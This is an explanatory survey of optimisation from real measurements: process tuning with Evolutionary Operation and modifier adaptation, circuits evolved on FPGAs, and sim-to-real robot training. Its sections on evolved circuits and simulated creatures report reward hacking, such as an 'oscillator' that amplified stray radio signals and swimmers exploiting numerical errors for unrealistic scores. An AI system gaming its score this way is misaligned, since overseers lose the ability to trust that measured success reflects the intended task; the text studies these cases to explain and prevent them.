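
*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, says that training often uses 5 to 20 predicted steps for each real one once the model has proved reliable, with the real steps still needed to keep its errors in check. A fixed rollout length is crude because a model can be reliable for dozens of steps from one state and for none from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore estimates the model's uncertainty during each rollout and adjusts the rollout's length accordingly. This relies on the estimated uncertainty being high where the model is wrong, which is hardest to check in states that the real data hasn't reached.

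## Industrial processes tuned with measurements from the running plant

A chemical plant produces measurements all day, and its owner can clearly judge success by the cost or profit of what it makes. But each trial takes up production time and can spoil the product. Engineers improve a running plant in two main ways. They either make small planned changes, which requires no model, or search a model for better settings and use measurements to correct the model.

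### Evolutionary Operation

Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, argued that a factory should run its processes to produce both the product and information on how to improve it. Technical staff were scarce, so ordinary plant workers had to be able to carry out the method during normal production. Unlike the evolutionary algorithms that Eiben and Smith describe, it has no population or random mutation, because someone plans every change in advance.

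Suppose a reactor normally runs at 150°C with a feed of 10 kilograms a minute. One cycle of the method goes like this:

1. Operators make one run at the usual settings and one at each of four variations, which combine 148 or 152°C with a feed of 9.8 or 10.2.
2. They record the yield of each run.
3. They subtract the average yield of the two cooler runs from that of the two hotter ones, which estimates the effect of temperature. They do the same for the feed.
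4. They compare the usual settings with the average of the four variations. If the usual settings do better, the plant may already be near a peak.

Yields vary from run to run, so one cycle rarely shows which settings are better. The operators repeat the cycle and average the results until an effect stands out from the noise. They then move the usual settings in the better direction and start again from there. *Evolutionary Operations*, by Bender, Douglass and Kramer, describes an information board in the plant where everyone can follow the results, and recommends studying only one or two settings at a time. The first cycle has no repeated runs, so the noise estimate comes from earlier work.

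In a laboratory, an experimenter would change the settings much more, because large changes have effects that are easy to see. On a full-scale process, large changes lead to extreme settings, where the product is very likely to be unsaleable (Rutten, 2015, *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*). Small changes keep the product within its specification, but their effects take many more runs to detect. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the estimated effect of temperature after $n$ cycles has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose $\sigma$ is one percentage point of yield and the hotter runs yield half a point more. It then takes 16 cycles, or 80 runs, before the effect is twice its standard error. If the operators halve the temperature change and the effect halves too, they need 64 cycles, or 320 runs. According to the trade magazine Canadian Plastics,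 it can take several weeks to justify a single move to new settings. The same calculation applies when companies test small product changes on live users.

Rutten compared Evolutionary Operation with the Simplex method in simulations. Simplex starts with one more trial than there are settings, then repeatedly replaces the worst trial with its mirror image on the other side of the rest. Simplex did better with little noise, while Evolutionary Operation did better with a lot of noise or more than three settings. Evolutionary Operation also needed far fewer measurements if operators tried only a well-chosen subset of the possible combinations of settings.

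Rutten also automated the method and used it to tune a real robot that plays badminton. The robot then used 5% less energy than with its existing energy-saving solution. When it had to move as precisely as possible, it used 52% less energy than with the existing maximum-precision version. A robot can repeat a movement many times in an afternoon without wasting any product, so these trials were much cheaper than most factory trials.

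The optimiser's curse has little effect on the method, because each cycle compares only five settings and the operators repeat all of them. But the method improves a plant only by moving to nearby settings, and each round starts with no indication of which direction is better, whereas a model can suggest one.

### Refitting the model and optimising it again

Plants that optimise their settings continuously usually have a model with equations for the reactions and the flow of heat and material. Rodger (2010), in *Dual Modifier Adaptation Methodology*, describes a two-step method as the industry standard. Engineers first adjust some of the model's parameters, such as reaction rates, until its predicted outputs match the measured ones as closely as possible. They then use the refitted model to find the best settings, and apply them to the plant. Once the plant has settled, they take new measurements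 and repeat both steps.

This works well if the model's equations are right and only some of their parameter values are wrong. If the equations leave out a reaction, the model may be unable to predict both the plant's present output and the effect of changing the settings, whatever parameter values are used.

A plant with a single setting $u$ shows the problem. Its true cost is $(u-3)^2$, so the best setting is 3. The engineers' model of the cost is $2(u-1)^2+b$, and they refit $b$ after each measurement. At $u=1$ they measure a cost of 4, so they set $b=4$. The model now predicts the present cost exactly, but its minimum is still at $u=1$. However often they repeat this, the plant will stay at a cost of 4 when it could reach zero.

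The refit corrected the level of the predicted cost but not its slope, which determines the choice of setting. Lambert and colleagues measured this objective mismatch in learned models, where better predictions didn't always give better control. A real refit would usually adjust more parameters and might move the plant closer to the optimum, but the method doesn't guarantee that the plant will reach it.

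Marchetti (2009) writes in *Modifier-adaptation methodology for real-time optimization* that the two-step method works well only if the model's structure is nearly right and operating conditions in the plant vary enough to identify the parameters. Marchetti adds that real plants rarely meet these requirements, and that the method may even settle at a point that breaks one of the plant's limits.

Engineers call a model adequate for a method if the method would stay at the plant's true optimum once it got there. In the example, the model is inadequate for the two-step method because even if the plant started at $u=3$, the next optimisation would move it back to $u=1$. Adequacy is hard to check for a real plant because nobody knows where the true optimum is.

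### Correcting the slopes instead

Modifier adaptation leaves the model's parameters alone. At the present setting $u_k$, the engineers measure how steeply the plant's cost changes with $u$. They then add a straight line to the model's cost that gives it the same slope at that point. If $\Phi_p$ is the plant's cost and $\Phi$ the model's, the corrected cost is

$$\Phi_k(u) = \Phi(u) + \left[\Phi_p'(u_k)-\Phi'(u_k)\right](u-u_k).$$

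They correct the model's constraints, such as a maximum temperature, in the same way, and also add a constant to each so that the model gives the right value at the current setting. They then search the corrected model for the best setting, apply it to the plant and repeat.

*Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, a 2016 review by Marchetti, François and colleagues, sets out the method's guarantee. If the settings converge, they meet the plant's own first-order optimality conditions, even if the model's equations are wrong. The settings then respect all the limits and, judging by the slopes of the plant's cost and constraints, no small permitted change would lower the cost.

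If there are no constraints and the method stays at a point, the corrected model's slope must be zero there. The corrected model has the same slope as the plant at that point, so the plant's slope is zero too.

The guarantee assumes exact slope measurements and doesn't ensure that the settings will converge. The method can also stop at the bottom of a shallow dip, where the slope is zero, even if a much better setting exists further away.

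To see how it behaves, take the same plant with cost $(u-3)^2$ and a model with cost $a(u-1)^2$. The plant's slope is $2(u-3)$ and the model's is $2a(u-1)$. Setting the slope of the corrected model to zero gives the next setting,

$$u' = u - \frac{u-3}{a}.$$

Here are the first few settings for two values of $a$, starting from the model's optimum at 1. In the last column, the engineers damp the method by making only a fifth of each recommended move.

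| Round | $a=2$ | $a=0.4$ | $a=0.4$, damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 9.75 | 2.75 |

With $a=2$, each correction halves the distance from the true optimum. With $a=0.4$, the model's cost curve is too flat, so each correction overshoots and increases the distance by half. Without damping, the method converges only if $a$ is greater than 0.5.

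Curvature is the only property of the model that affects $u'$, so a model with the same curvature but an optimum at 100 would give the same sequence from the same starting point. If $a=1$, the model's curvature equals the plant's and the engineers reach 3 in a single move. If $a$ is negative, the model curves the wrong way and its corrected cost has no minimum.

Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*, conclude that the model's adequacy matters much more than its accuracy. For modifier adaptation, adequacy mostly means having the right kind of curvature at the plant's optimum, which engineers can ensure by choosing a model whose cost function curves upwards everywhere. They add that with a perfect model, the first search finds the optimum and no correction is needed. With a very crude model or none, the method may still reach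 the optimum, but only after many rounds on the plant. The plant measurements therefore determine where the search ends, while the number needed depends largely on the model's quality.

### A comparison on a simulated plant

Rodger compared the two methods on the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem. The plant was a simulation in which three reactions turn feeds A and B into two valuable products and other substances. Both methods used a model with only two reactions, so its structure was wrong. Both methods could change the reactor temperature and the flow of B.

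The two-step method improved on the initial settings but stopped at a profit just over 2% below the best possible. Modifier adaptation reached the optimum, though it took quite a few rounds because Rodger applied only a quarter of each correction.

Rodger repeated the comparison with two other initial models. Modifier adaptation always reached the optimum. The two-step method's endpoint changed only when the new model differed in a parameter that the method doesn't refit. In another test, Rodger limited how much unreacted B could leave the reactor. The two methods ended close together, but the two-step method's settings broke the limit. Rodger also changed the inflow of A partway through a test without giving either method a measurement of that flow. Modifier adaptation followed the optimum fairly well, while the two-step method moved the flow of B in the right direction but the temperature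 in the wrong one.

These tests favour modifier adaptation because Rodger gave it the plant's exact slopes, with a modest random error added in the noisy tests. Slopes this accurate are available in a simulation but not from a real plant. Rodger then had the method estimate the slopes from settings it had already tried. It still reached the optimum when there was no measurement noise, but less directly, and some runs didn't converge when the damping was too weak. A 2% loss is also small enough that poor slope estimates could cause a larger loss than the wrong model structure does. The two-step method needs no slopes from the plant and works fairly well with noisy measurements.

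### Trials on physical equipment

Gottu Mukkula, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *An Application of Modifier Adaptation with Quadratic Approximation*, tried a version of modifier adaptation on a pilot plant in Leverkusen, Germany, that made a lithium compound in a coiled tube. A program set the flows of three feeds to maximise profit. The tube had no cooling jacket, so the mixture had to be below 54°C when it left the tube. The program's model treated a five-step reaction as a single step. A magnetic-resonance sensor measured the concentrations at the outlet.

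The program began with small changes to estimate the slopes and nine further runs at settings spread across the permitted range. By the third round after that, the flows were close to the optimum that a more detailed model predicted. During the seventh round, workers replaced a feed container, and the new feed had a concentration of 20.6% instead of 20%. Nobody entered the new concentration into the control system, but it affected the measured slopes, and the program responded with changes that improved the plant's performance.

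The response to the new feed shows an advantage of measuring the real plant, since neither model included the change. The trial is weaker evidence that the corrections were needed in the first place. The simple model put the best flows at 4.32, 8 and 6.7 kilograms an hour, and the detailed one put them at 4.21, 8 and 6.65, so using the simple model's answer without corrections would have started the plant close to the predicted optimum. The program also kept changing the flows until the trial ended after 18 rounds. This had almost no effect on profit, but plant operators don't usually want such changes.

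The 2020 paper by Marchetti and colleagues reports two other trials. In one, they optimised a commercial fuel cell that makes up to 1.5 kilowatts of electricity from methane. At a demand of 1 kilowatt, its efficiency rose from about 55% to 64% within two hours. The fuel cell has four inputs, and its best operating point lies where four limits meet, such as the highest permitted temperature or the lowest permitted air flow. The engineers therefore only had to shift the model's limits to match the measured ones, without measuring any slopes. This simpler method is called constraint adaptation.

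Different limits mattered when the demand rose to 1.25 and then 1.5 kilowatts. The model was used to identify which four applied each time, and it could do this without predicting temperatures or voltages accurately. However, the gain of nine percentage points is relative to the fuel cell's initial settings, not the settings the uncorrected model would have recommended, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the measurements.

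The other trial flew a 2.5-square-metre kite in figures of eight on a 35-metre line. The aim was to increase the tension in the line, because a kite that pulls harder can generate more power. Wind made every measurement noisy, so the program averaged the tension over seven loops before each change. It adjusted only the height and curvature of the path, the settings that mattered most according to an analysis of the model.

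During a flight of about half an hour, the average tension rose from roughly 80 to 135 kilograms. The kite flew a fixed path before the program started and after it stopped, and the tension was low both times, so a change in the wind is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The fixed path was rather high and narrow, though, and a better initial path would have left less to gain. The best path also varied with the weather, and was much wider in light winds than in strong ones. Calculating it from a model alone would have required an accurate model of the kite and a good description of the wind.

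### What the measurements cost

According to Gottu Mukkula and colleagues, industry doesn't use these iterative methods very widely, despite the large literature on them. They cite ethylene plants as the most successful application. The costs of measuring a running plant may partly explain the limited use.

The hardest part is estimating slopes from noisy data, which Gao, Wenzel and Engell call one of the major challenges in practice, particularly when there are several settings to optimise. The simplest way to estimate a slope is to measure the cost at $u$ and at $u+h$ and divide the difference by $h$. In the worked example this gives $2(u-3)+h$ plus noise, so on average the method settles at $3-h/2$ instead of 3. With $h=1$ it settles around 2.5. With $h=0.1$ it settles around 2.95, but noise affects the slope estimate much more. If each cost measurement has a random error with a standard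 deviation of 0.05, the error in this slope estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7. With $a=2$, this shifts each new setting by about 0.18 in a random direction. As in Evolutionary Operation, smaller changes disturb production less, but their effects are harder to distinguish from noise.

This method also needs an extra run for every setting in every round. A plant with ten settings would spend most of its time on probing runs, many at worse values than its current ones. Engineers can reduce the number of probing runs by reusing earlier runs, as Rodger did. They can also measure slopes only in the directions that matter most, as with the kite, but then the guarantee covers only those directions.

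Estimating the slopes also takes time. They should compare the plant's long-run behaviour at different settings, so engineers normally wait for temperatures and flows to settle after every change. In a slow process, the raw materials or the weather may have changed by then. One solution is to use measurements taken while the plant is still settling. In the fuel cell trial, the program made a correction every five minutes, long before the temperatures were stable. *Economic MPC with modifier adaptation* estimates the slopes themselves during this period. In tests on a simulated Williams-Otto reactor and a hybrid laboratory plant, the method reached the optimum despite errors in the model.

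The most serious drawback is that the plant may exceed its limits on the way to the optimum. The guarantee applies only to the point where the method converges, and Marchetti notes that limits can be broken even if the plant starts well within them. The model is correct only near the current setting, but a single move can go far beyond that, as in the worked example, where the setting jumps from 1 to 6 when $a=0.4$. A move like that could overheat a reactor before the method converges.

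Engineers can add a safety margin, take smaller steps or use a faster controller that keeps the plant within its limits while the optimiser runs. A margin gives up some profit. Smaller steps slow the search, and Marchetti and colleagues note in their 2016 review that fast convergence often conflicts with staying within the limits.

### Learned models of the plant

Modifier adaptation learns only a straight-line correction to the model and discards most of what earlier runs showed. The program at the Leverkusen plant used more of this data by fitting a quadratic curve to the measurements and taking the slopes from the curve, which averages out some of the noise. In each round, it optimised either the corrected chemical model or the curve, whichever had better predicted the latest changes in the plant. In a simulated test of the same process, the curve predicted better in every round, so the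 chemistry in the model contributed little once there were enough measurements. But a quadratic needs at least 10 measurements for three settings and 66 for ten. The curve is also reliable only near the measured points, so the program restricted each move to a region around the current settings.

Researchers can also fit more flexible models to the same data. Matias and Jäschke proposed estimating the slopes with a neural network, according to Gottu Mukkula and colleagues. Other researchers fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to the difference between the plant and the engineers' physics-based model. The engineers' model then gives a rough prediction everywhere, and the Gaussian process corrects it where there are measurements.

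*Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (2024) covers learned models that altogether replace a slow or expensive evaluation, such as a chemical experiment, a change to a process or a detailed simulation of fluid flow. The same technique works for all of these, but a model trained on a simulation, like XSoma's world model, also learns the simulation's mistakes.

A learned model can also help before the small steps begin. Evolutionary Operation needs a reasonable starting point, and Rutten found that a Gaussian process fitted to a few measurements spread across the range of settings could provide one. These measurements require large changes to the settings, so they suit a laboratory or pilot plant better than a factory in production.

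## Circuits and robot controllers evolved in hardware and in simulation

A trial on a reprogrammable chip takes seconds and wastes nothing, unlike a trial on a running chemical plant, so a search can score every candidate on the real hardware. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes such a search.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells with a memory that sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from. Writing new bits into the memory changes the circuit. No setting could damage this chip, so a computer could load random circuits for weeks without anyone checking them first.

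### Telling two tones apart

The circuit's input was a square wave at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and its output had to stay at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor. Thompson provided neither, and limited the search to a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas the waves repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond. Many people thought it would be impossible for such fast parts to measure something up to about 100,000 times slower.

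Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, which allows about $10^{542}$ different strings. The search began with 50 random ones. To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each tone. If $i_t$ is its reading for tone $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, the score was

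$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t - k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\right|.$$

This rewards any difference in average output between the two tones, whichever tone gives the higher output. Thompson chose the constants $k_1 = 1/30{,}730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30{,}527.973$, which differ by less than 1%, so that circuits that merely copied the input to the output would score zero. When both constants were 1, small errors in the integrator gave these circuits some credit, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier experiments had failed with a cruder score, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1 and so gave little credit for small improvements.

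The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with a 70% chance of combining two parents and an average of 2.7 random bit flips per string.

After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 1,100 its output was an almost steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone. By generation 1,400 that behaviour had disappeared, and the circuits instead produced very strange waveforms that were mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 3,500 the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations required about 250,000 five-second trials and took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

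### Why a digital simulator would have missed it

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that held each cell's output constant in turn and kept each change that didn't lower the score. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Several of these had no chain of connections leading to the output. Holding one of these cells constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell received the value it computed. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

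Thompson and Paul Layzell later examined the circuit in more detail. Every part they could observe was inactive while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. They simulated the circuit with many combinations of delays and stray capacitances, and also rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked. Bird and Layzell suggest in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the timing may depend on parasitic capacitance, the small, unintended storage of charge by a chip's components.

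A digital simulator treats each cell as a switch that is either on or off. Designers follow rules that keep this simplification accurate, such as using a clock to make each part wait until the others have settled. Thompson's circuit breaks those rules, and in a digital simulator a cell can't affect an output it isn't connected to. The simulator would therefore score the circuit poorly and rank worse circuits above it, which is a value inversion.

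Testing the simulator's top ten candidates on the chip would not have helped, because a good candidate that scored too low in the simulator would not have been among them.

A more detailed simulator could have included the missing physics, but according to Thompson it would have needed equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) note in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that simulating hardware this closely often takes too much computation and is likely to be slower than running the hardware itself. Testing on the real hardware was therefore less demanding than simulating it in this experiment.

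Simulated searches can also find unusual designs if the simulator includes the effects they rely on. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes an oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. The oscillator produced a 4 kHz signal by combining two much faster oscillations of almost equal frequency, which drift in and out of step.

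The benefit of the real trials is less clear. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but acknowledged that a "genius designer" might prove this wrong. The task is also easy with a clock, and the paper doesn't compare the circuit with the result of a search in simulation, so it doesn't show that such designs are usually worth having.

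### What the circuit depended on

During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within five degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Each time, the output for one of the tones flickered briefly to the wrong voltage. The circuit's only means of measuring time were the resistance, capacitance and delays of its components, all of which change with temperature.

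Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. The search had recovered perfect performance after 100 more generations, which took about seven hours of trials, or 2% of the original run.

The search scored every circuit on one patch of silicon, at roughly one temperature. Those conditions never varied enough to lower a score, so nothing selected against designs that depended on them. Access to real physics made the circuit possible but also made it fragile. Designers' rules exclude many efficient circuits, but they ensure that the same design works on every chip of the same type.

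Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found similar problems on a modern chip. When they loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, its frequency varied by about 6%. They then evolved a different oscillator on one chip and copied it to the other three. On two it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at an entirely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. At 7°C the chip produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed up. It resumed its usual behaviour once it was back at its normal temperature.

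The score caused part of the difficulty. A microcontroller counted how many times the voltage rose past a threshold in one second, and the search rewarded circuits whose count was close to the target. The score did not require these rises to be evenly spaced, and the best circuit produced irregular dips in a high voltage. Its count also varied by as much as 100 from one measurement to the next.

### Evolving circuits under varied conditions

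Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring how well it did on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this wouldn't slow the search. In a later experiment, he took the population that had evolved on one chip and continued the search on five chips kept at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

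Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, repeated the task under varied conditions and also provided a 6 MHz clock signal, which circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and it behaved in a digital simulator exactly as it did on the chip. One explanation is that varied conditions penalise any circuit that depends on the peculiarities of a single chip. This favours circuits that rely only on behaviour all the chips share, which is also the behaviour digital simulators describe. But the clock made an ordinary digital solution much easier, so the varied conditions may not fully explain the result.

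Evolved circuits can also tolerate some faults that the score didn't test for. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands evolved a robot controller in physical hardware that turned echoes from two sonars directly into pulses for two motors to steer the robot away from walls. The controller had 32 bits of memory and a few other components, and it still worked if a memory bit got stuck at 0 or 1. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to mutation. A mutation that changes a bit has the same effect as a stuck bit, so the search tends to settle on designs that still work after small changes.

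Another approach is to let a circuit fail when conditions change, then rerun the search. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a logic gate that evolved at 27°C and gave wrong outputs as the temperature approached 180°C. Engineers then evolved a new gate for 180°C. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, used the same method to restore circuits at up to 280°C. This suits a spacecraft that nobody can repair, provided the spacecraft can score circuits by itself and do without the damaged one during the search.

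### An oscillator that became a radio

Layzell built a board of programmable switches that could connect components in almost any arrangement. He used it to evolve oscillators from ten transistors and no capacitors, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search no early progress to reward. He also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise.

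Bird and Layzell report that 10 of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. These circuits also depended on their particular parts, since replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the expected parasitic capacitance didn't oscillate.

Some other circuits did not oscillate steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were stable enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Tracks on the circuit board and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms served as an aerial. When someone moved a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

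The physics in these trials was real, so this was reward hacking, which was possible because the score rewarded amplification. Moving the computers during the tests or measuring for longer might have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to do so.

Layzell's other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only when he connected the oscilloscope he used to observe them, because it gave current a path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Once he reloaded them, they worked whether or not the iron was plugged in.

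Bird and Layzell argue that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor like this radio is practically impossible, because whoever writes the simulation has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit. But when they represented the oscilloscope as a resistance in a simulation, the simulated circuit worked. A simulator can therefore include an influence once people know about it, and real trials are most useful for revealing influences nobody thought of.

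### Errors that simulated evolution has exploited

Searches run in simulation have found many errors in the simulators. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and warned that such creatures will exploit any bug that lets energy leak in, even rounding errors. Some of his swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that numerical errors built up and carried them along at unrealistic speeds. In work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, soft robots sank slightly into the floor between time steps and gained free energy when the simulator pushed them out.

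Some of Robert Feldt's programs for braking a landing aircraft exploited a different kind of error. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded almost no force, so a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft got an excellent score.

Simulated electronics has the same weakness. Layzell explains that standard circuit simulators model transistors accurately only in conventional arrangements, while evolved circuits are often unconventional. For example, John Koza's group could not build some of the many analogue circuits it evolved because its simulator allowed extremely high currents.

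*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, collects first-hand accounts of such surprises, which people in the field had previously shared mostly among themselves. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a search can exploit a simulator's errors. Cases from many unrelated programs make it unlikely that one careless programmer is to blame.

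But the collection can't show how often this happens, because it includes surprising results without counting the searches that ended normally. Researchers are more likely to remember and write up a creature that swims by twitching than one that works as expected. Exploits could also be underreported, since a small one that adds 5% to a score may go unnoticed.

Retellings have distorted the story further. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) presents the evolved radio as a circuit that "cheated", and the radio has become much better known than the ten runs that produced real oscillators. At least half of the 20 runs worked as Layzell intended, although he doesn't give the number that produced radios. Some people have also confused the radio with Thompson's circuit, or described his tone detector as a speech recogniser.

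### Using noise to hide the simulator's details

Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, looked for ways to stop evolved controllers from relying on errors in a simulator. In 1995 he, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with three levels of noise: none, the level they had measured on the real robot, and twice that level. Behaviour on the real robot matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was close to the measured level. Controllers evolved without noise could rely on details that were more exact in the simulation than in reality, while those evolved with too much could come to depend on random jolts that the real robot didn't receive. Ha and Schmidhuber's video-game experiment later showed a similar pattern.

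Jakobi then developed what he called minimal simulations. The programmer models reasonably well the few features of the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs. Everything else in the simulation varies at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on any of these varying features will do badly in some trials, so the search favours controllers that ignore them. The features that matter also vary a little, because even a careful model of them is slightly inaccurate. Domain randomisation, which researchers now use widely to train robots, works on the same principle.

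According to Layzell, controllers from these simulations worked very reliably on real robots, even in noisy conditions. One made an eight-legged robot walk and avoid obstacles, and others recognised shapes or followed moving objects. Basic walking took only hours to evolve. However, the method requires someone to know which features the behaviour needs. A minimal simulation of Thompson's chip would have treated parasitic capacitance as an irrelevant detail, and the search would have produced circuits that didn't depend on it.

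### A simulated design that flew in space

Some simulators are accurate enough to use without such precautions. NASA needed a small antenna for each of the three satellites in its Space Technology 5 mission. A team led by Jason Lohn and Gregory Hornby evolved the shape of a bent wire a few centimetres tall, scoring each shape with standard antenna simulation software. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, and therefore the antenna requirements, the team evolved and built a new design within about four weeks.

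NASA built and tested antennas that had been evolved in simulation before launching its Space Technology 5 mission in 2006. A pair of the evolved antennas had an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones. The evolved antennas looked like crumpled paper clips, a shape a human engineer would have been unlikely to propose. A simulated search can therefore produce unusual designs that work when built.

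The antenna's task suited simulation because physicists know the equations for radio waves around a metal wire precisely, and the software can solve them well at this scale. The wire also has no moving parts, and nothing in its surroundings changes in response to it. A walking robot is harder to simulate because its feet slip and strike the ground, and a small error in one step affects the next.

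### Learning where the simulator is right

A few trials on a real walking robot can show which simulated results to trust. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux suggested that the controllers with the best simulated scores often exploit badly modelled physics. In their transferability approach, published in 2013, the search therefore aims mainly for a high score in simulation and a small difference between simulated and real behaviour.

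Measuring the difference between simulated and real behaviour for every candidate controller would require thousands of real trials. Instead, the robot occasionally tries one candidate, and the program records the difference. It uses these few measurements to estimate the difference for untested controllers, assuming that similar behaviours transfer to the real robot about equally well. The search then favours controllers that do well in simulation and behave like those that have transferred well.

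Koos and colleagues tested this method on a small wheeled robot navigating a maze and a four-legged robot with eight motors learning to walk. In both cases they found controllers that worked well on the real robot after about ten real trials. The method steers the search away from behaviour that the model predicts badly but, unlike modifier adaptation, doesn't correct the model's errors. It therefore also avoids behaviour that would work better in reality than in simulation.

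Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret went further in 2015, with a six-legged robot that had to keep walking after damage. They searched in a simulation of the undamaged robot, but kept many gaits instead of one. They described each gait by the share of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground, and stored the fastest gait they found for each combination of these values. After about 40 million simulated trials, they had stored roughly 13,000 gaits.

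When the robot is damaged, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed. A statistical model, again a Gaussian process, then adjusts the predictions for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relies on a broken leg does badly, the model also lowers its predictions for other gaits that use the leg in the same way. The robot repeats this until it has measured a speed that is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

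Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in five ways, including removing a leg. It usually found a working gait in under two minutes, after a median of eight real trials. The simulation did not include the damage, so its ranking of gaits was often badly wrong. The method worked because the repertoire was varied enough to include gaits that hardly used the damaged leg. If the search had kept only the 13,000 fastest gaits, most might have been small variations on the same way of walking and could have failed together.

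## Robot experiments comparing real, simulated and learned training environments

Cully and colleagues' damaged robot only had to choose among gaits stored in advance. Most robots now run neural networks that turn sensor readings into movements many times a second, and a few real trials aren't enough to train such a network from scratch. Training has to happen in a simulator, in a world model, on the robot itself, or in some mixture. In 2026, several teams trained policies for the same task in more than one of these environments and tested the results on real hardware.

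### What simulators get wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) surveys how simulated robots differ from real ones. Contact is one of the most important differences. When a gripper closes on a cup, both surfaces deform slightly, and the friction between them depends on how fast they slide. Simulators usually reduce this to a few contact points and a simplified friction rule, because more accurate calculations take too long. A grip that holds in the simulator can therefore slip in reality. The friction rule also needs accurate parameters, which are hard to measure and change as parts wear.

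Most simulated motors deliver the commanded force at once. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and the battery's voltage drops under load, which leaves the robot with the least force when it needs to accelerate hardest. Firmware in the motor controllers may also filter commands in ways that the manufacturer doesn't disclose. Many simulators add the same kind of random noise to every sensor reading, whereas real cameras blur and distort images, and a depth sensor's errors vary with distance and surface.

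*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds two less obvious differences. Simulated episodes may start from positions that rarely occur in reality, and the simulator may define success differently. For example, a simulator that checks only where a cup ends up would count the task as a success even if the cup were lying on its side.

A simulator can be wrong in many ways without causing a large sim-to-real gap, which is the difference in a policy's performance between simulation and reality. For example, wrong colours don't affect a policy that doesn't use colour. Simulators reproduce depth more faithfully than colour, so engineers often give robots depth measurements instead of colour pictures.

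### Calibrating the simulator and randomising it

One remedy is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. They record the robot's states as it carries out a series of commands, replay the same commands in the simulator, and adjust masses, friction and delays to reduce the average squared difference

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\rVert^2.$$

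A simulator's default settings can be far from the real values. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent estimate friction, bounciness and the length of a pendulum from single videos. The agent ran trial simulations and compared their motion with the recording. Its estimates were off by 4.2% on average, compared with 25% for typical values supplied by a language model and 119% for the physics engine's defaults.

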